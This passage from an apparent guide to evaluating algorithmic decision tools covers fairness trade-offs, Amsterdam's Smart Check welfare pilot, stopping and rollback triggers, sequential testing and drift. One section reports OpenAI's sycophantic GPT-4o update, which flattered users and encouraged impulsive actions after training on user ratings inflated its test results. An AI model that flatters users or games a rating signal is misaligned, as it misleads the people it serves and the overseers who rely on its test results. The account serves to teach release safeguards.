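The same kind of disagreement had already arisen over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that both claims could be true, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

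Her argument rests on one equation, which is the formula for precision rearranged to give the false positive rate:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × sensitivity

If two groups have different base rates, a tool with the same precision for each group cannot also have both the same false positive rate and the same sensitivity for each, except in extreme cases such as a tool that never raises a wrong flag. With Amsterdam's base rates, a tool with equal precision and equal sensitivity would be 1.67 times as likely to flag a blameless non-Dutch applicant as a blameless Dutch one.

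Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of 0.3, 30% really have the feature.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the feature have the same average score in both groups.
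- Balance for the positive class: people with the feature have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p. If people with the feature average x and people without it average y, then px + (1 − p)y = p, so (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). Two groups with different values of p can share the same x and y only if y is 0 and x is 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can hold approximately only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. These results apply whether an algorithm or a caseworker assigns the scores.

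Lighthouse Reports went further, comparing the problem to a game of whack-a-mole: where base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition "will always" increase it by another. Neither theorem implies this, and Smart Check's own figures supply a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled a random quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants:

| | Non-Dutch, before | Non-Dutch, after | Dutch |
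|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 39.8% | 34.6% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged share of the group | 17.7% | 13.3% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 32.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of real errors missed | 40.8% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

Four of the gaps shrink, one of them to nothing, and the fifth stays the same. This would be a bad policy, because it throws away good flags and treats people differently by nationality, which may itself be unlawful. But it shows that several gaps can narrow at once, and a more accurate model might do this without losing good flags. The theorems do rule out closing every gap, so after this change the city could not have closed the remaining gaps in false positive and false discovery rates while keeping the share of missed errors equal.

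The trade-off occurred in Amsterdam, where the city's correction narrowed the gap in false positives but widened the gap in false discovery rates. Chouldechova calculated that, for COMPAS, matching both precision and false positive rates between black and white defendants would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended. She thought accepting unequal precision might be better, at least in some cases.

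### Choosing a measure is a policy decision

Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. It reasoned that unnecessary investigations harm people, so that burden should fall evenly, whereas the false discovery rate mainly measures how efficient investigations are.

The choice is defensible, but equal wrongly flagged shares would not mean equal risk for blameless applicants. At the base rates above, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still be 31% more likely to be flagged than a blameless Dutch one, because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants are blameless. A group with many real errors can therefore look well treated by this measure because it has few members who could be wrongly flagged.

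The measure does have the practical advantage that a city can calculate it from just the size of each group and the results of investigating flagged applications. The false positive rate also requires an estimate of how many unflagged applications were in order, which means rechecking a random sample. The invented benefits agency chose the false positive rate for its evaluation plan and should pay for that recheck, because the main harm it wants to prevent is the investigation of people who have done nothing wrong. If a flag instead led to an offer of help with the form, the harm would fall on the people it missed, and the agency should compare the share missed in each group.

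Analysts can calculate these consequences, but they cannot use statistics to decide who should bear the remaining errors. In Amsterdam, city councillors heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, told the journalists that questions such as "What is bias?" are political or ethical. Someone accountable to the public should choose the measure, and record the reasons, before anyone knows which measure would make the system look good.

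### A test without consequences, and a correction

The city first ran the trained model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, and their findings had no effect on the applicants.

The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

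To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data so that some past cases counted more than others. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had been labelled as worth investigating and more weight to those who had not. It did the opposite for Western applicants.

Suppose, for example, that the data contain 1,000 applicants from each group, and that 600 of the non-Western applicants and 400 of the Western applicants have the label. Weighting each of those 600 by about 0.83 and each of the other 400 non-Western applicants by 1.25 makes both sets count as 500 applicants. Swapping the two weights does the same for Western applicants. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the model gains less from features that merely correlate with nationality.

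On the test data, the correction made the share of applicants wrongly flagged almost the same for Western and non-Western groups. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, the city told the public that Smart Check treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than staff did.

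But reweighting corrects only the differences somebody has looked for. The model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents before the correction, and the gap grew afterward. A city spokesperson said the bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women. An evaluator can check such combinations, but each contains fewer people, so the results are less certain.

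### The live pilot

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model screened all incoming applications, nearly 1,600, from June to August 2023. The results now affected real people, although a flag did not automatically lead to rejection. One enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated, and a third employee made the final decision.

The pilot failed both of the city's criteria. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. The model was also biased again, this time mostly against the opposite groups. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

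Lighthouse Reports attributed the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which fits the unusual mix of cases in the training data. The city could have raised the threshold fairly easily. The reversal is harder to explain, because the reweighted model had treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally on the earlier applications. The new applicants may have been different, or staff may have judged them differently. The gap between men and women also reversed, although the city had never reweighted by gender.

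According to the Pulitzer Center story, a person reviewed each application alongside the model during the pilot. But Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both accounts may be partly right, since officers did review the applications the model flagged, but reviewing only those applications is not an independent screening.

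In the earlier test, caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Because the pilot dropped the comparison with caseworkers, the city had to decide without knowing whether the model's 22% gap was larger or smaller than the one caseworkers would have produced that summer. It could have kept the comparison by randomly assigning half the applications to caseworkers, or by having caseworkers screen every application without seeing the model's result.

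### Could chance explain the reversal?

With 1,600 applications, chance could plausibly explain the gap. How plausible that is depends on how often the model wrongly flagged people, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. That is 120 men and 146 women, or 22% more women than men. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least this large would still occur in about 8% of such pilots. If it had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the figure would be about 16%, and with 20% and 24.4%, about 3%.

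Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. The journalists examined eight demographic splits. If the splits were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be 34%, but they overlap. Several gaps reversed together, which makes chance a less convincing explanation. However, the same people appear in every comparison, so this is weaker evidence than several separate pilots would provide.

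An evaluator would need about 2,000 men and 2,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 18.3%, according to the sample-size formula for a trial. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have added about 6,400 applications, enough for this comparison but perhaps not for comparisons of smaller groups.

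The data are also in some doubt. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results, though the conclusions were much the same.

Stopping the pilot was still defensible. De Koning acknowledged that the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating. The model had also failed to reduce investigations, so continuing would have exposed more applicants to possible discrimination without a demonstrated benefit.

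### Stopping, and what remained

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he was ending the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Much of the process is worth copying. The city measured its caseworkers' bias before the pilot, tested the model where it could not harm anyone, published what the system did and stopped when the results were bad. Without the live pilot, the city would have had only the encouraging results from the earlier test.

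Some critics think the city should never have reached that stage. De Zwart called the project "fundamentally a bad idea" and questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, had told the city in March 2022 to stop the experiment. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city had already removed age and some other variables in response to the council's comments. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* lists the project as an example of participation in which the council gave "valuable input", but does not mention that the council wanted the project to end.

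Amnesty International shares the objection. It wants a ban on government risk-profiling algorithms, and wants agencies to stop using them until the ban is in place (Van Trigt, 2026). *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society) reports that people who do not receive benefits overestimate how much recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, and that a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust only slightly. These objections concern whether the state should profile applicants at all, so better error rates would not answer them. An organisation has to settle that question before it designs a pilot.

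Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, argues that ending the pilot also meant going back to caseworkers, whose screening the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Their argument is a good reason to measure and correct bias among caseworkers, but a weak case for Smart Check, which had not been shown to do better. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

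## Setting the results that lead to a pause, a rollback or a redesign

Amsterdam ended its Smart Check pilot after the model failed both of the city's criteria. When nobody has set criteria, the people who chose the system tend to decide whether to continue, and they can usually find an encouraging number in the results. Experienced researchers also neglect to set criteria. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reported that 22 of 38 cancer trials had no rule for stopping early if one treatment proved better.

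A trigger is a result, fixed in advance, that obliges a named person to take a named action. "We will stop if there are too many wrong flags" is too vague to oblige anyone to do anything. The benefits agency's version has six parts:

- Indicator: the tool's precision, based on an independent recheck of its flags.
- Threshold: 35%.
- Amount of evidence: the lower end of the 95% interval must reach the threshold.
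- Time window: flags raised during the three-month pilot.
- Action: no extension until the tool meets the threshold.
- Person responsible: the head of quality.

Leaving out part of the rule for a pause, rollback or redesign creates a loophole. If the rule sets no time window, for example, a sponsor can keep the pilot going until it has a good month.

### Six possible decisions

| Decision | What happens | Finding that fits |
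|---|---|---|
| Extend | More staff or offices get the system | The benefit is clear and every limit on harm holds |
| Hold | The pilot continues at its present size | The evidence is too thin to decide |
| Pause | Staff stop using the system on new cases | Serious harm is possible and nobody yet knows the cause |
| Roll back | Staff return to an earlier version or to the old process | The harm began with a change, and what came before was safer |
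| Redesign | The organisation changes the system, its task or the workflow, then evaluates again | The fault has a known cause that someone can fix |
| Retire | The organisation ends the system's use for good | A fair test found no worthwhile benefit, or no redesign could remove the harm |

A team can pause a system before it knows what went wrong, so a pause suits the first hours after an alarming report. The team should diagnose the fault before a rollback, because returning to an earlier version achieves nothing if that version has the same fault. If flags reach the benefits agency's caseworkers after the agency has paid, neither a pause nor a rollback will help much, and the agency should redesign the workflow.

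*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes rules for choosing between extending a system, continuing the pilot, redesigning and stopping. A system must pass separate tests for risk and value, and expected value cannot make up for a failed risk test. If evidence is missing, the pilot continues. The logic is clear, but the thresholds are Srivastava's own assumptions and the examples are synthetic, so the paper doesn't show that the thresholds work.

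He also limits what a pass covers. A pilot in which caseworkers review every flag does not support letting the tool suspend payments by itself. He lets results from a small volume carry over to at most six times that volume, and only with a stated and tested justification. The sixfold cap is arbitrary, but some cap is sensible because queues and workarounds often appear only when volume grows.

### Where a threshold comes from

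The agency starts from the baseline, which is its caseworkers' precision of 40%. It will accept 35% from the tool because it expects the tool to find many more errors.

The relative cost of errors provides a check on that number. Suppose finding a real error is worth b, and wrongly flagging someone does harm worth c. A set of flags does more good than harm if precision × b is greater than (1 − precision) × c, so the break-even precision is:

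c ÷ (b + c)

If the agency judges that the benefit of finding an error (b) is twice the harm of a wrong flag (c), the break-even point is 33%, just below its threshold. If a flag leads only to a phone call and b is ten times c, the break-even point is 9%. If a flag suspends the payment and b equals c, it is 50%. The tool, at 41%, and the caseworkers, at 40%, would both fall short, and the agency should then stop suspending payments based on flags from either.

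Precision alone doesn't limit how many people the tool wrongly flags. At 35% precision, 1,560 flags a month would include 1,014 wrong ones, compared with 600 today. By the same two-to-one judgement, finding 240 more errors justifies at most 480 more wrong flags, or 1,080 in total, which is 11.7% of the 9,200 correct applications. If the tool finds fewer extra errors in the pilot, this limit has to fall too.

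Some harms call for an absolute limit, whatever the average benefit. Suppose the rate in the earlier example, one eviction in every 10,000 applications, is what would happen if nobody checked the tool's flags. With 120,000 applications a year, that means 12 evictions. If the agency sets a limit of two, its checks must stop at least ten of the 12, or 83%. In general:

share that checks must stop = 1 − (limit ÷ expected harm without checks)

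A system may need no checks in a small pilot but need them in production. In Srivastava's example, a company uses AI to issue refunds and will tolerate losses of up to $300,000 a year. Unsafe refunds make up 1% of the total and cost $200 each. At 300 refunds a day, expected losses are $219,000 a year without any checks, which is within the limit. At 1,644 a day, they are $1.2 million, so checks must stop 75% of unsafe refunds. Reviewers who can read only 600 refunds a day and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they read will stop about 31%.

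An organisation can measure how well its staff catch mistakes by planting test cases. If staff stop all 29 planted cases, the organisation can be 95% confident that they would stop at least 90% of similar cases. To show a stop rate of at least 95% at the same confidence, it needs 59 planted cases with none missed, or 93 with one missed. The benefits agency's 83% requires 17 with none missed, or 27 with one missed. Planted cases do not measure how often the tool makes such mistakes in ordinary work, and they test only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

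### How much evidence the precision rule needs

For an observed precision p among n flags, the usual approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). Here is how the same 41% fares with different numbers of flags:

| Flags rechecked | 95% interval | Lower bound reaches 35%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31.4% to 50.6% | No |
| 234 | 34.7% to 47.3% | No |
| 400 | 36.2% to 45.8% | Yes |
| 530 | 36.8% to 45.2% | Yes |

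A three-month pilot of 1,500 applications, the size considered earlier, would produce only about 234 flags. That is too few for the agency to approve the tool, even if it performed exactly as advertised.

Four hundred flags are better but still leave a lot to luck. The tool passes if at least 160 are right, and a tool with a true precision of 41% will pass about two times in three. With 530 flags, its chance rises to 80%, but the pilot has to cover about 3,400 applications to produce that many.

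Falling short of the rule is also different from being shown to be bad. With 400 flags, the agency can read the result in three ways:

| Right flags out of 400 | Where the interval lies | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 160 or more | Wholly above 35% | Meets the rule |
| 122 to 159 | On both sides of 35% | Hold and collect more |
| 121 or fewer | Wholly below 35% | Redesign |

Deciding on the middle row in advance is important because a sponsor will be tempted to treat a result there as a pass and an opponent to treat it as a failure.

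### Accepting "not much worse"

The five-point gap between the caseworkers' 40% and the tool's 35% is a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss on one measure that an organisation will accept in return for a gain elsewhere. An evaluation shows non-inferiority only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening used this approach for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of the last one. Its planners allowed the rate with AI to be up to 20% higher than with two radiologists, a ratio of 1.20. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the observed ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening passed because 1.18 is below 1.20. The confidence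 interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Strictly, the agency should apply its margin to the difference between the tool and the caseworkers, because the caseworkers' 40% is also an estimate. If that 40% comes from one month's 1,000 flags and the tool's 41% from 400 flags, the estimated difference is one point in the tool's favour, with an interval from 4.7 points worse to 6.7 points better, so the tool still narrowly passes.

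Allowed declines can also add up. If the agency lets precision drop by up to five points with each new version, it could fall from 40% to 25% in three updates without any version failing its test. The agency should therefore compare every version with the original baseline.

### Checking more than once

Nobody wants to wait three months to learn that a tool is delaying people's payments. But frequent checks raise false alarms, because each one is another chance for an unlucky run of cases to look like a real effect. Pocock calculated how quickly the problem grows when two treatments are in fact equally good, and how strict each check has to be to correct it:

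| Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm if each check uses the 5% level | Level per check that keeps the overall chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 4 | 13% | 1.82% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

His method requires the organisation to fix the number of checks in advance, space them evenly and apply the level in the last column at each check. In one lymphoma trial he describes, tumours shrank in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and 31 of 59 on another. The p-value was about 0.04, which would have been significant if this had been the only planned test. But it was the last of five checks, each of which required a p-value below 0.0158, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

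Suppose the benefits agency compares late payments on 3,400 applications in the pilot with 3,400 randomly chosen applications that caseworkers handle without the tool. It plans four checks, so it will pause if a p-value falls below 0.0182. These results are invented:

| Check | Applications in each group so far | Late with the tool | Late without it | p-value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
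| 1 | 850 | 58 | 43 | 0.12 | Continue |
| 2 | 1,700 | 115 | 85 | 0.029 | Continue |
| 3 | 2,550 | 178 | 128 | 0.003 | Pause |

An agency using the ordinary 5% level would have paused at the second check. Under the stricter rule, another 850 applications went through a tool that was probably causing delays. The agency should weigh the two possible mistakes when it sets the threshold, since an unnecessary pause takes a few weeks, while a missed harm costs applicants money they may need for rent. For harm triggers, it could reasonably accept an overall false-alarm rate of 10% or more, while keeping the stricter level for any claim that the tool is beneficial.

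Pocock's limits are the same at every check. O'Brien-Fleming limits, a common alternative, are extremely strict early on and close to the ordinary level at the end, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains. They add little to the size of a trial. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, one early check raised the maximum from 500 people to between 502 and 519. O'Brien-Fleming limits suit a decision to extend, where early good results shouldn't count for much. Pocock's limits are better for monitoring harm because they make it easier to stop early.

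Many software companies first release a new version to a few randomly chosen users, which engineers call a canary test, and they often want to check the results continuously. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) provides a test that remains valid however often they check. The test starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the versions differ and updates the odds after every error. If the versions do not differ, the odds have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 to 1, so engineers can stop as soon as the odds reach that level.

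That freedom makes a difference harder to detect. In the simplest version of the method, which treats every possible size of difference as equally likely, the agency's odds at the third check would be only about 4 to 1, so the tool would stay in use. The agency would do better with a few planned checks, unless it expects large differences.

All these methods have two practical problems. If investigations take six weeks, the results at each check are six weeks old, and more people have passed through the system in the meantime. Staff who hear interim results may also change how they work, so Pocock recommends some secrecy about those results. The agency can have someone outside the pilot office run the checks and tell the caseworkers only if a trigger requires action.

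### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened, although outsiders cannot check the details.

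The update did well in OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests appeared to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines discouraged it and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Managers released the update because of its good test results, despite the testers' concerns.

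One of those numbers was weaker evidence than it looked. The A/B tests counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of ratings to the model's training signals. A model trained to please users was therefore likely to do well on those tests.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people used the faulty version for several days even though the rollback was fast.

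OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and might let volunteers try some updates early.

A numerical trigger would not have caught this problem, because nobody was measuring it. Thresholds therefore need to be paired with a rule for warnings that don't fit any indicator. The benefits agency could require a written answer to every written warning from a tester or caseworker, and hold any extension until that answer is given. A manager could still dismiss a good warning, but would have to give a reason and sign it.

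### What makes a rollback possible

OpenAI could roll back in a day because it still had the previous version and could switch users to it. A rollback would be harder for a benefits agency, which may need to return to a process that depends on people.

A rollback needs a working fallback, and the only good evidence that a fallback works is a rehearsal. INFORMS recommends a tested way to shut the system down and warns against systems that only one engineer can deploy or fix. Nobody can roll back such a system when that engineer is away. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a safety analysis, includes a stricter requirement: an organisation that finds it can no longer roll back safely must restore that ability before the AI system takes any more safety-relevant actions.

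Version control is harder with a purchased product. The agency has to know which model, instructions and flagging score produced each flag, and its contract should require the vendor to keep the previous version available. An old model may also fail if the agency has since changed the application form.

Rolling back to the old process works only if staff can still do it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. That study followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who checked patients' bowels for growths. In procedures without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients during the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% during the three months afterwards. Differences in the patients or the season may explain part of the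 fall, so this is an early warning rather than an established effect.

The agency can reduce the risk by keeping a random tenth of applications on the old process and rotating caseworkers through that work. This preserves the caseworkers' skills and provides a permanent comparison group, but applicants in that group miss whatever benefit the tool brings.

Finally, restoring the old software does not help people the faulty version has already harmed. If a fault went unnoticed for two months, the tool would have raised about 3,120 flags, of which at least 1,840 were probably wrong. The agency has to find those people, restore any payments it stopped and correct their records, without waiting for each of them to appeal. The safety analysis applies the same principle to evaluations, so an organisation that based a decision on a faulty test must repeat the assessment and put right the consequences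 of that decision.

### The benefits agency's triggers

The agency's full set for a pilot of 3,400 applications, with a comparison group of the same size, might look like this:

| Indicator | Requirement | Evidence and window | Action if not met | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of flags | Lower 95% bound at least 35% | Recheck of all flags, about 530, by the end of the pilot | Hold if the interval includes 35%; redesign if it lies wholly below | Head of quality |
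| Correct applications wrongly flagged | Upper 95% bound at most 11.7% | The same recheck, plus a random sample of unflagged applications | Hold if the interval includes 11.7%; redesign if it lies wholly above | Head of applicant services |
| Errors found before payment | More than in the comparison group, at the 5% level | Both groups, end of pilot | Redesign; retire if the redesigned version also fails | Head of quality |
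| Late payments on correct applications | No increase at the 1.82% level | Four checks, 850 applications per group apart | Pause | Head of applicant services |
| Severe harm, such as an eviction after a wrongly cancelled payment | No confirmed case | Any time | Pause the same day; roll back if a recent change caused it | Head of applicant services |
| Planted cases that would wrongly cancel a payment | Caseworkers stop all 17, or 26 of 27 | Spread over the pilot | Hold, and redesign the screen or the training | Head of training |
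| Wrong-flag rates in different groups | Highest rate no more than 1.2 times the lowest | End of pilot | Hold; pause if the 95% interval for the ratio lies wholly above 1 | Equality officer |
| Staff hours per error found | No higher than the baseline | Time study in the last month | Redesign the workflow | Operations manager |
| Written warnings from staff or testers | An answer within five working days | Any time | Hold until someone answers | Head of legal services |
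| Return to the old process | Complete within one working day | Rehearsal before the pilot and before each extension | Hold until a rehearsal succeeds | Operations manager |

The agency extends the tool only if the tool meets every requirement. Each owner also needs a deputy and the authority to act without asking the project's sponsor. Some systems are subject to legal duties to stop, which a later section covers.

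The requirements in this table are hard to meet, even for a good tool. A tool that performs exactly as advertised and treats two equally large groups alike has about an 80% chance of meeting the precision requirement, 88% for wrong flags and 90% for group differences. If these results were independent, it would meet all three only 63% of the time. Most failures would lead to a hold, which delays the tool but doesn't mean rejecting it. More triggers would make such delays more common, so the agency should include only those it would act on.

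These triggers apply to the pilot. After launch, cases arrive continuously and the tool may deteriorate slowly, so monitoring it requires the alarm methods in the next section.

### Are thresholds arbitrary, movable and slow?

Setting thresholds involves judgement, which people often conceal. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of 168 trials in major medical journals, found that 98% stated their margin but only 45% justified it. The choice of margin can decide the result. With 41% precision on 400 flags, the benefits agency's tool passes with a five-point margin but fails with a three-point one.

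An organisation can test how much its choice of value matters by trying several reasonable ones. In Srivastava's test of the refund system, the most profitable set of checks exceeds the company's loss limit if an unsafe refund costs $200 or $300, but not if it costs $100. The company should therefore first find out what an unsafe refund costs. An organisation with no threshold still makes the same judgement, but only after seeing the results.

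A more serious objection is that people move thresholds under pressure, and rules often leave room for this from the start. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's policy on halting development when safeguards fall short at 50%. The policy allowed the chief executive and another senior officer to approve interim measures that provide the same level of assurance, but did not define those measures in advance. The reviewers wanted an explicit point at which development stops, and conditions for withdrawing a model already in use.

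Sometimes a threshold should change, for example when interviews show that wrong flags do more harm than the agency thought. A reasonable rule is that the agency may tighten a threshold at any time but may loosen one only for the next evaluation, with written reasons and approval from outside the project. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a UK study, used the simplest protection, which was to have the group managing the trial agree a five-point margin before the study began. A determined chief executive can still override all of this, and written triggers can probably do no more than make the override visible.

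Delaying a system can also harm patients. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists, with no loss of specificity. Together with the interval cancer rates, this implies about 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. A region that screens 100,000 women a year and waits a year to adopt such a system would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening. Some of those cancers might never have caused harm, since interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, but waiting would still do some harm.

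The agency can weigh the two risks using its own judgement that an error found is worth two wrong flags. If the tool performs as advertised, each month brings 240 more errors found and 320 more wrong flags, a net gain of 160 units (240 × 2 − 320). If the agency's cases are harder and sensitivity and specificity drop to 60% and 85%, as in the earlier example, each month brings 80 more errors found and 780 more wrong flags, a net loss of 620 units (780 − 80 × 2). Waiting is better than launching at once if the chance of this drop is above about 21% (160 ÷ (160 + 620)).

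This calculation assumes that the agency would discover a bad tool equally fast either way, and that it could fully reverse the damage. Both assumptions favour launching at once, so the real break-even chance is lower. If the tool is well tested and its errors are harmless, the same calculation can favour a shorter pilot. Srivastava similarly compares the cost of a pilot with the value of the information it could provide, and recommends against paying for one that costs more than perfect information would be worth.

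### Do 95% of AI pilots fail?

How often a sound gate should stop a pilot depends partly on the share of pilots that should not proceed. The 85% and 95% failure rates that consultants and journalists often cite for AI projects don't measure that share.

The 85% failure figure comes from a 2018 press release in which the research firm Gartner predicted that, through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. This was a forecast, and a project can produce some erroneous outcomes without failing. The International Institute for Analytics' *On AI, Deflate Both the Positive and Negative Hype* points out that nobody had studied even a systematic sample of AI projects to see how many fail. People often attribute a similar figure, 80%, to the research institute RAND, but RAND was citing others. For its own study, RAND interviewed 65 experts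 about the causes of failure, as ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* reports.

The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from NANDA, a project that began at the MIT Media Lab. It spread through *MIT report*, a Fortune article by Estrada (2025) with a headline stating that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. Wiblin (2026) went back to the report and found that 60% of the organisations surveyed had investigated custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. Most of the other 95% had therefore never piloted such a tool, and a quarter of the organisations that did pilot one succeeded.

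The report also set a high bar for success, a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that broke even counted as a failure. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) reports that Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the same point. The report's authors were also developing the kind of AI agents that it recommends as the remedy.

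Wiblin's corrected figure of a quarter is not reliable either. Raynovich notes that it is unclear which group the report's 5% refers to. If it refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, as Wiblin believes, about three of the roughly ten that ran pilots succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for three out of ten is 7% to 65%.

Other surveys give very different answers because they count different things. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) cites a Capgemini finding that 88% of pilots never reached production and an S&P Global finding that companies had abandoned 42%. ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that 31% of the AI uses it studied were in full production, double the share a year earlier. These firms sell research or advice to companies adopting AI, and most of the pilots they count are commercial projects, not systems that decide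 who gets a benefit.

The benefits agency can't use any of these figures to estimate how likely its own tool is to work. Every pilot that ends before production also counts as a failure in them. Smart Check would count as one, although its pilot kept a model with serious problems out of regular use.

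## Detecting drift after launch

A system that passes its pilot can get worse in production even if nobody changes it. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. Their models, inputs and alert thresholds stayed the same, but all four became less accurate.

Drift is a change after launch in the cases a system handles, the outcomes, or the relation between them. It can make earlier test results invalid. Few organisations seem prepared for it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

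### Three kinds of drift

Let x stand for everything the benefits agency's tool reads in an application, such as rent, income and household size. Let y, the outcome, be 1 if the application contains an error worth investigating and 0 if it does not. P(x) is the mix of applications, P(y) is the base rate of such errors, and P(y|x) is the probability of such an error in an application with particular contents.

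| Kind | What changes | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), while applications with the same contents are as likely to be faulty as before | Many more self-employed people apply |
| Label shift | P(y), while faulty and correct applications each look the same as before | Local advice centres close, and mistakes of every kind become more common |
| Concept drift | The probability of an error given the same contents | A new rule counts a lodger's rent as income, so an application that leaves it out is now faulty |

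Covariate shift can do harm even if the tool treats every application as before. Suppose the tool finds 82% of the errors in employees' applications and 62% of the errors in self-employed people's applications. If self-employed people make a tenth of all errors, the tool's overall sensitivity is 80%. If their share rises to three tenths, sensitivity falls to 76%.

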